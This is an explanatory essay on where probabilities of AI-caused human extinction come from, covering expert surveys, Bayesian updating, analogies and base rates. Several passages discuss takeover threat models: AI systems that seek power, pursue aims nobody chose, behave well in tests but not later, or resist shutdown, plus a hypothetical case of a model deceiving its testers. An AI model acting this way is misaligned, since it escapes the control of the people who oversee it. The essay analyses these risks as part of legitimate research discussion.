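# Where priors about AI catastrophe come from and whether they can be justified

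## What a prior about AI catastrophe is

A prior about AI catastrophe is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction, or a disaster near that scale, before considering a particular body of evidence or argument. People's priors differ widely, so two people who read the same papers and see the same test results can change their estimates by similar amounts and still have estimates that are far apart. The probability a person ends up with is often called p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

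For years, mostly AI researchers discussed such estimates. They reached the wider public on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the probability at ">10% within the next decade". His estimate is therefore for the death of every human by September 2036. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He called the risk from present models "low", GDN Online reported, and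 did not explain how the extinction would happen.

Many critics objected more to putting a number on the risk than to the fear itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the number "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of aviation records. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. Forecasters normally earn trust by predicting whether a specific event will happen by a set date, then waiting to see if they were right. This is of little use for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it happened.

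Some people who give numbers concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, without giving a time frame. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him telling CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Part of the confusion came from careless handling of events and dates. Shendruk gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which more than doubles the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's figure, if that risk is spread evenly. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reported that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. Hubinger may have changed his mind, but he could have held both estimates at once. Existential risk also includes outcomes that people survive, such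 as a permanent loss of control over their future, and the 80% had no ten-year limit.

### What a panel of experts had answered

The ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run between May 19 and June 10, 2026, had already produced much lower numbers. LEAP repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on past, mostly short-range questions. One question concerned a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses roughly that threshold to distinguish between catastrophic risks, from which humanity could recover, and existential risks, from which it could not.

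The first row below gives the median expert's overall forecast for this event, as it appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The other two rows give the experts' answers under two assumptions about how far AI advances by 2030, taken from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
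|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's 10% and the 10% in the bottom right corner are for different events with different deadlines, and both differences make the disagreement larger than it looks. If AI killed everyone by 2036, that would also count as a LEAP catastrophe by 2050, so nobody can consistently give extinction by 2036 the higher probability. An expert who gives the LEAP event 2% must therefore give Hubinger's event 2% or less, while Hubinger put it above 10%.

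Assuming faster AI progress would not obviously close the gap either. Under rapid progress, the median expert still gave only 5% by 2050, half of Hubinger's minimum. Hubinger may have something faster in mind than the survey's scenario, since GDN Online reports that he worries about models that improve themselves. The experts gave a median 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, but they doubted that a disaster would be much larger. In their written reasons, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths could reach a tenth of humanity.

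A median also leaves out how much experts disagree with each other and how uncertain each expert is. Across all the questions in an earlier report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts.

The critics' complaint also applies to these low numbers. Neither 0.08% nor Hubinger's 10% comes from counting catastrophes. Shendruk accepts this and regards a pooled expert forecast as also baseless. But anyone who finds 10% absurd and 0.3% sensible is relying on a prior and needs to explain that prior.

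### How evidence moves a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A prior is a person's credence before taking in a given body of evidence, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. Bayes' theorem relates the two.

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% makes odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Write C for "the catastrophe is coming" and E for the evidence:

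$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}$$

The posterior odds are on the left, and the prior odds are at the far right. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A person updates by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

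Published estimates show how much a prior matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group sceptical of the danger put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and a worried group put it at 20%. Existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. What would it take to move someone from the sceptics' figure to 20%?

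To move from a prior of 0.12% to a probability of 20%, a person needs evidence that is about 208 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The prior odds are 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012, and the target odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the target odds by the prior odds gives about 208.

That is a lot to require of a single observation. Because no probability exceeds 1, evidence this strong must have a probability below half a percent in a world where no catastrophe is on the way. Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to the same strength. Three with a likelihood ratio of about 6 each are enough, and eight with a ratio of 2 each slightly overshoot, raising the probability to about 23.5%. But the pieces must be independent, meaning that each keeps its full ratio once the others are known. Eight reports of the same kind of misbehaviour, from similar models in similar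 tests, would therefore not double the odds eight times.

A more ordinary piece of evidence would be testers catching an AI model deceiving them. In this invented example, that discovery has a 90% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it is not, since models might well deceive testers in worlds where people later fix the problem. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which moves a sceptic from 0.12% to 0.18% and a worried person from 20% to about 27%. Both have updated correctly, but the worried person has gained about seven percentage points and the sceptic almost nothing, so each may well think that the other has failed to take the evidence into account.

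The weakness of this exercise is that its inputs are invented. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that a researcher may know that AI systems can be made to deceive in the laboratory, yet have no model that connects such findings to a "15% chance of extinction". In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is a judgement, like the prior. Bayes' theorem ensures that a person's credences are consistent with each other, but it supplies neither the prior nor the ratio, so two people who agree on every laboratory result can still differ over both.

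### Three things that go by the name "prior"

When people argue about priors in this field, they often mean different things by the word.

Philosophers sometimes use "prior" to mean a credence held before any evidence at all, an "ur-prior". No actual person has ever had one, because anybody who can understand the sentence "AI will kill all humans by 2036" already knows what humans are, roughly what a computer does, and that humanity has survived so far. The ur-prior is a theoretical device, the credence that would remain if we removed everything a person has learned. It matters because Bayes' theorem always needs a prior, so the first prior in a chain of updates can't come from evidence.

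In ordinary conversation, "prior" more often means a person's credence before hearing the arguments about AI. By then the person already knows a lot about technology, history and people. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's own experience of this stage. Until recently, climate change was his "anxiety of choice". In a recorded conversation in January 2025, his main argument against the danger began with the idea that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him, and he avoided reading them, partly because he feared what he would owe his grandson if they turned out to be persuasive. Few people write down a number at that stage. Most have to reconstruct it after hearing the arguments, and there is no reason to think they do so accurately.

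Forecasting researchers use "prior" to mean the number a forecaster reports at the start of an exercise. A LEAP respondent's answer from June 2026 is a prior in this sense if researchers compare it with the same person's answer in a later wave. The respondent may have spent ten years reading about AI risk before giving the first answer.

Mixing these up leads to mistakes. If somebody starts from the sceptics' 0.12% and then updates on the standard arguments for AI risk, they are probably counting those arguments twice, because the sceptics had heard at least some of them before they answered. Hubinger's figure is best read as a posterior, because his job is to study these systems. Critics who ask where it comes from are therefore asking both what evidence moved him and what he would have believed without it. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom)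 of 10% inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Such a figure would depend little on evidence and could be quite close to a prior.

### Where a starting number comes from

People who know some history but have not yet weighed the case of AI itself can base a prior for AI catastrophe on the record of similar cases. Forecasters call this the outside view. For example, Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, asked what share of species go extinct because a newly capable species arises, drawing on large animals that died out soon after humans reached them and island birds that met invasive mammals. The estimates ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%.

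The inside view is based on the causal details of the case, such as whether companies will build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, whether that AI will pursue aims nobody intended, and whether anybody could stop it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is an inside-view reason because it concerns a specific step in one account of how a catastrophe could happen. The number of past extinctions doesn't bear on it directly.

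Many forecasters combine the two views by taking a prior from the outside view and then treating the details as evidence. The result depends heavily on which record they start from. Suppose someone uses the 6.69% as a rough prior for human extinction through AI. To reach 20%, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, whereas someone starting from 0.12% needs a ratio of 208. But forecasters have to choose the record using inside-view beliefs about what AI is like, for example when they judge that it resembles a new species more than a new industrial technology. The inside view can also mislead, because a detailed story can persuade people while leaving out the step at which things would have gone differently.

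So both methods rest at some point on a judgement that goes beyond the data, and philosophers disagree about what could justify it. Objective Bayesians hold that a prior is justified when rules of rationality beyond the axioms of probability single it out, or nearly do. Defenders of imprecise credences say that thin evidence justifies only a range of probabilities that includes every value the evidence leaves open. Intuitionists about priors would accept a careful, direct judgement of how plausible the catastrophe is, and would deny that any formula could replace it.

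## Arguing from analogy

A forecaster who judges that advanced AI is more like a new species than a new industrial technology is reasoning by analogy. An argument from analogy begins with a source case that people know something about, such as the rise of humans among the other apes, and a target case they want to know about, such as the rise of AI among humans. Because the two cases share some features, the arguer concludes that the target case will have the same outcome as the source case, or a similar one.

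Shared features alone give an argument from analogy little support. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. But he had no account of which of these features, if any, had made the Earth fit for life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* includes Reid's argument among its examples and explains the usual vocabulary. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the accepted similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the accepted differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse put the two cases in adjacent columns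 of a table, with similarities running across and causal relations running down. She thought a good argument needs a causal relation in the source case between the shared features and the outcome, and she rejected an argument if the target was already known to lack something essential to that relation.

Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but his prediction was still reasonable. Franklin also wanted the prediction tested ("Let the experiment be made"), and nobody can run a comparable experiment on human extinction.

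The philosopher Paul Bartha sets a looser requirement. The arguer must state a clear connection, such as a cause or a mathematical proof, between the shared features and the outcome in the source case. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference that would break it. On this account, the arguer doesn't need to count similarities. That AI runs on silicon is an objection to comparing it with a species only if living tissue helped bring about the outcome in the source case.

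### The second-species argument

The best-known analogy in the debate compares AI to a species that outdoes ours. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem, and others call it the second-species argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a version about chimpanzees, which comes to this:

1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They have that control because they are more intelligent.
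3. AI may become more intelligent than humans.
4. So humans may lose control of their own fate to AI.

By "intelligent" Carlsmith means good at a loose cluster of things such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. Hesse's columns make it easier to see what the argument depends on:

| | Source: humans and chimpanzees | Target: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Humans plan, learn and communicate better than chimpanzees | Future AI does these things better than humans (a forecast) |
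| Negative analogy | Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution | People design, train and select AI |
| Neutral analogy | Humans have aims that conflict with what chimpanzees need | Unknown |
| Outcome | Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees | AI decides what happens to humans? |

The first premise is true of chimpanzees but only partly true in general, because humans have limited control over some species, such as rats in cities. The premise is also about control rather than extinction. Chimpanzees are endangered but still exist, partly because some people pay to protect them. Reaching Hubinger's conclusion, the death of every human, requires an additional premise about what AI would do once it had control.

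An advantage in intelligence doesn't always bring control, which weakens the second premise. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that much of the human advantage comes from accumulated culture and technology. This doesn't obviously remove the danger, because AI systems could also form groups, build on one another's work and use technology, and people can copy software far more easily than they can train an apprentice. But if shared knowledge gave humans control, forecasters should care less about how intelligent one AI system is and more about what large numbers of them can do together.

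Carlsmith supports the third premise by pointing to the brain's physical limits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can run about ten million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences make it hard to believe that human ability is anywhere near a ceiling, though they don't prove that faster hardware makes a better planner. The premise needs less defence now than it did in 2021, but it is still a forecast. The main similarity in the table is therefore one that people expect but haven't observed, which makes the conclusion uncertain too.

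Carlsmith thinks the most important weakness lies in the negative analogy. Chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people write the training objectives for AI, choose the data, test the results and decide what to release. Dog breeding may be a closer source case because people steer how dogs turn out, and people have stayed in charge of them.

Defenders reply that steering a process is different from controlling its outcome. No breeder has tried to produce an animal that plans better than the breeder does. AI developers can select only on the behaviour they see, so they may keep a system that behaves well in tests for reasons that stop applying later. Carlsmith adds that a system that would sometimes seek power in unintended ways could be much easier to build than one that never would, and could still look attractive enough to release.

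This reply seems good enough to keep the argument from being dismissed, because the difference is no longer known to break the connection, but it doesn't show that the connection holds. How much control developers have over the aims of the systems they train is a question about machine learning, which evidence about chimpanzees can't answer.

### Evolution, electricity and corporations

Defenders often answer that question with a second analogy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare the training of AI to natural selection. Selection favoured humans only for passing on their genes, but it produced creatures that want sex and sweet food, and that invented contraception and artificial sweeteners once they could. Learning what evolution selected them for doesn't make people start to care about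 it.

A process that selects by results keeps whatever inner drives produced good results in the environment where it selected them. In a new environment, those drives can stop producing good results. AI training also selects by results, since it repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers towards whatever scores better. A model could therefore end up with aims that served it well in training but that nobody chose.

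Evolution and AI training differ substantially. Evolution had no foresight, while developers can notice a bad tendency and train against it. Selection acted on genes, which shape a brain only loosely, and most of what a person values comes from learning after birth. Training acts directly on the network itself, and much of the training data is human writing. One can also dispute how badly evolution failed by the measure of reproductive success, given that about eight billion people are alive.

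The evolutionary comparison shows that selecting for a result can produce a capable agent that doesn't aim at that result, because this has happened at least once. That matters to anyone who thought it impossible. But one case can't show how often this happens or how large the gap tends to be, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. To support that view, they also need to argue that a great many possible aims would fit the same behaviour in training, and that very few of those aims, pursued by something powerful enough, leave room for people. Readers who find this further argument convincing have little need for the evolutionary comparison.

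The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this family of comparisons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object that both the hopeful and the fearful treat AI like a separate species, and they argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity are a better source case. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and working practices to suit electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption helps safety because organisations, habits and regulations change at a human pace, which leaves time to find faults and fix them.

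"Normal" in this sense is compatible with enormous change, since electricity changed nearly everything. The analogy's weak point is that electricity doesn't plan. A power station can fail badly, but it doesn't try to stop engineers from switching it off. Carlsmith draws this contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up. If future AI pursues its own aims, it will lack the feature that made electricity manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people decide how much power to hand over to AI and can keep it a tool. That may be right, but then their confidence depends on what people will decide, and the history of electricity is only loosely relevant to that.

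Corporations and states look like a compromise between the two. They pursue aims, they outdo any individual at many tasks, and humanity has lived with them for centuries. People can find the analogy reassuring because courts, elections and rival firms keep these institutions in check, or alarming because the East India Company, a trading firm, came to rule much of India. The analogy can therefore support either outcome, depending on which corporation comes to mind.

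Both uses of the analogy are weakened by the fact that corporations consist of people. Their abilities depend on what their staff can do, and human values guide them in ways that would not hold for a corporation with no humans, as Carlsmith notes. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or strike. An AI system that needed no staff would not face these limits, which have so far made large organisations survivable.

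### Surgery or an asteroid

Some analogies focus more on what happens if nobody builds the technology than on how likely a catastrophe is. Opponents of rapid development have often compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects this comparison because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people a day would still die from disease, ageing and other causes that it might end. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and leaving a fatal condition untreated.

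Bostrom then does the patient's sum. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that success would extend this to 1,400 years, roughly what a person could expect if the yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 0.97$$

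The 97% is the highest risk of catastrophe at which the gamble still lengthens the average life. Bostrom takes the probability of catastrophe as an input and doesn't estimate it. If success brought only 60 years in place of 40, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%. Both calculations count only people now alive, so they leave out the loss of every later generation. Bostrom is open about this restriction, and in a preface to the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

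A surgeon may risk killing a patient partly because of the untreated disease and partly because the patient has agreed. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader similarly complained that the comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences, which may include wanting their children to have happy lives or simply wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral perspective implies and would not endorse it all things considered. That is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the comparison, since most readers will assume that a patient having "risky surgery" has agreed to it.

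Yudkowsky answered Bostrom on X with a mocking parable, "Asteroid of Immortality", in which superintelligence is an incoming asteroid and the person reasoning like Bostrom about eternal life is a cultist rather than a surgeon. Replacing surgery with an asteroid changes what the reader expects to happen, but Yudkowsky gives no further argument for the change. A patient who does nothing dies of the disease, whereas an asteroid destroys what it hits unless someone deflects it. Astronomers can calculate an impact from an object's mass, speed and path, even if no such object has ever struck their planet, but nobody has an equally settled theory of what a superintelligent system would want. In the parable, Yudkowsky therefore assumes the part of his case that his opponents dispute.

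Each of these comparisons comes with a default outcome, which influences people's estimates before anyone offers evidence. Suppose two people agree on every row of the table above, but one starts from chimpanzees and the other from electricity. The first assumes by default that humans lose control, then lowers their estimate of catastrophe somewhat because people train AI. The second assumes that society adapts, and raises their estimate somewhat because AI might have aims of its own. They may still reach very different estimates, and each will probably feel that the other has the burden of proof.

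It isn't clear that anyone has the burden of proof. A default deserves respect only if the connection behind it also holds for AI, which depends on facts about AI. The two people would do better to argue about whether future systems will pursue aims that their developers can't correct, since the analogies to chimpanzees and electricity imply opposite answers to that question.

### Whether an analogy can support a number

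John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they will agree in another is 0.9. This rule doesn't work for AI because the result depends on how the properties are counted. "Plans better than humans" could be one property or five, and splitting it up raises the score of the chimpanzee comparison without adding any information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rule treats the known properties as a random sample, when in practice advocates of an analogy pick out similarities and critics pick out differences. No one has found an acceptable general rule to replace Mill's.

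A more modest use of analogy is to show that an idea is plausible, meaning worth investigating. Plausibility in this sense has no degrees, since a hypothesis either passes this first screening or fails it. Bartha's own justification of analogical argument supports only this use. Mill dismissed Reid's argument about other planets because people knew so little about them, while the philosopher Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid had concluded so little. Similarly, the second-species argument seems reasonable when it concludes only that humans may lose control, but much less so when someone attaches a percentage to that conclusion.

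Carlsmith bases his estimate of the danger on six premises, not on the analogy with chimpanzees. He gave each premise a rough credence on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and in 2021 arrived at about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

It is also difficult to treat an analogy as evidence. Most people who hear the second-species argument already knew that humans dominate chimpanzees, so they learn no new fact that they could use to update by Bayes' theorem. Yet people do change their minds when they hear it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone with a rule for raising credences without new evidence will accept a set of bets that they consider individually fair but that together are certain to lose money. Some Bayesians answer that people may reasonably revise their priors after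 reflection, as long as they follow no fixed rule. This avoids the losing bets, but it leaves no way to determine from the theory how large the revision should be.

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, suggested using analogy more narrowly, to show that a hypothesis deserves a prior high enough for observation to make a difference. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of one in a billion would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 million to reach 20%, so in practice no laboratory result would matter. A good analogy is a reason to abandon a prior that low. It helps much less in choosing between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%, since evidence could realistically move either.

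If someone established a general law that the more intelligent agent always ends up in control, it would apply to AI directly, and the analogy with chimpanzees would be unnecessary. Without such a law, the usual way to get a probability from an analogy is to collect many similar cases and count how they turned out, as Freitas-Groff did with species that met a more capable newcomer.

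## Reference classes and base rates

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an outcome occurred, and the set of those cases is the reference class. If 3 of 100 comparable bridges failed within fifty years, an engineer who knows nothing else about a new bridge can take 3% as a prior.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff defends starting this way by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that the outside view is usually more accurate than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. But forecasters who do well with base rates usually have records in which the outcome sometimes happened, and humans have never gone extinct.

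### When the count is zero

To estimate a base rate, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that a reasonable observer might have feared would end humanity. The published figures imply that there were 81. None of them ended humanity, so dividing 0 by 81 gives a risk of 0% for the next such invention. That estimate is far too confident, just as three safe flights don't prove that an airline never crashes.

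The standard repair is to treat the chance of disaster per invention, *p*, as unknown and to spread credence over its possible values. A beta distribution does this with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

$$f(p)\propto p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the chance of disaster is *p*, an invention turns out safe with probability 1 − *p*, so each safe invention multiplies the distribution by 1 − *p*. After *n* safe inventions the exponent of (1 − *p*) has grown by *n*, and the average has fallen to

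$$E(p)=\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

It's as if the forecaster had already seen *a* disasters and *b* safe cases before starting to count. Freitas-Groff sets both parameters to 0.5, a choice known as the Jeffreys prior. It puts extra credence on values of *p* near 0 and near 1, on the idea that many kinds of event almost never happen or almost always do. The result is

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}=\frac{0.5}{82}\approx 0.61\%$$

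A uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely, sets both parameters to 1. The formula becomes 1/(*n* + 2), Laplace's rule of succession, and 81 safe inventions give 1/83, or 1.2%. Statisticians use both priors to express ignorance, but one gives twice the risk of the other.

The way of counting matters even more, since the same history can give different estimates. Freitas-Groff also grouped the inventions into distinct categories, of which there seem to be nine, and the Jeffreys prior then gives 5%. A third count, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that raise plausible fears of extinction, comes to about seven and gives 6.33%.

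Before any trials, both priors also give an average probability of 50%, which has the strange implication that somebody using either one when technology began would have given the first threatening invention a 50% chance of ending humanity. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, encountered the same fault when estimating when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

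Davidson began by treating each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have started, as a trial that failed to produce AGI. With 64 failures by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years. That figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

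Davidson addressed this by choosing the probability of success on the first trial using common sense and several reference classes. Notable mathematical conjectures, for example, had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. For technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, the estimates ranged from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50. Davidson preferred 1 in 300. With one imaginary success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. After 64 failures, 1/300 therefore falls to 1/364, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 4%.

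Davidson also counted researchers' working years and computing power as trials, and assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. This gave a central estimate of 8%, with plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. These estimates are now outdated, since they date from March 2021 and the method deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were and how fast they were improving.

Davidson's remedy also works for threatening inventions. If the first one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, 81 safe inventions reduce the estimate for the next one only to 1 in 1,081, or about 0.09%. The record is too short to estimate *p*, the true risk per invention, precisely. Eighty-one safe inventions are only about twice as probable if *p* is 1 in 10,000 as they are if it is 1 in 100, so the answer depends mostly on a person's prior over *p*.

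A clean record is better at ruling out high risks, and this doesn't require a prior. At a risk of 5.53% per invention, 81 safe inventions in a row would have had only a 1% chance of happening. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the same reasoning to the survival of our species. If the yearly rate of extinction is *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is

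$$P(\text{survival})=e^{-\mu t}$$

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, and about 10% if it were 1 in 87,000. The yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The lower figure implies a risk of less than 0.06% over fifty years.

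An obvious objection is survivorship bias, since only a surviving species can examine its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it at most doubles the bounds in their simplest model. The record would be much weaker evidence only if humans needed an almost fixed and very long time to become capable of studying their past, and they find that implausible.

But the bounds cover only dangers that early humans also faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, then by his estimate the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. Humanity's survival for two thousand centuries is evidence that the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes is low, but it isn't evidence about AI, which is new.

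### Freitas-Groff's five classes

Freitas-Groff drew priors for human extinction from five reference classes, including past inventions. The table gives the results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by abler ones | Share of species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
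| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction from asteroids, exploding stars, engineered diseases and other dangers | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Past threatening inventions | Chance of extinction after a clean record | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI incidents | Chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from past accidents | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious or fatal fault | About 1 in 5 billion to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

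The known threats give the lowest numbers partly because killing everyone is difficult. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably gives too low an estimate for AI, because an AI system with a goal might pursue survivors and an asteroid doesn't. But asteroids are known to exist and to hit planets, so someone who finds the case for dangerous AI more speculative could reasonably choose a lower number for AI.

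The incident figures are very weak. Few AI accidents had killed anybody, so Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical curves to a handful of deaths and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths. None of the curves passed a test of fit. The published range also seems to contain an error, because the geometric mean is higher than the highest value used to calculate it, which is impossible. The top figure looks like a ten-year risk, and the corresponding fifty-year risk would be about 0.5%.

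Product defects are hardly a better reference class. The 58.5% figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, and the lowest figure is a rough chance of dying from recalled meat. To use either to estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster has to decide how serious a fault in an AI system must be to be comparable to a faulty airbag, or to one that kills someone.

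Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, the next most to the known threats, and much less to the rest. The weighted arithmetic mean across the classes is 3.75%, and the weighted geometric mean is about 0.03%. Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes give priors for extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

A separate calculation, which also used governments and corporations as a reference class, estimated that AI might come to control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans. Such control could turn out well or badly, and Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human power, should fall between the two ranges.

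### Two averages for the same species

The 6.69% and the 0.524% come from the same collection of figures. The highest figures are for large animals, which lost about 50% of species and 67% of genera (groups of related species) soon after humans reached them. Losses were heavier where humans arrived suddenly, at 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia and 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. The lowest figure is for plant-eating mammals that people introduced to islands, which didn't increase the extinction of native birds.

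Most of the figures in between come from dividing the 50% by the number of species in a larger group that includes humans, so they all rest on the same extinctions, such as those of mammoths and giant sloths. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for great apes is an eighth of the 50%, or 6.25%. Humans are also one of about 450 primate species, which brings the average down to 0.11%.

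The arithmetic mean of those three figures alone, 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, is 18.8%. Freitas-Groff takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and 1 to 899. The cube root of their product is about 1 to 24, or 4.0%. The 50% accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic mean, and changing 0.11% to 0.01% makes almost no difference to it. The geometric mean gives a tenfold difference in odds the same weight wherever it occurs, so the small figures pull it down. The same happens in the full collection, where the two averages differ by a factor of about thirteen.

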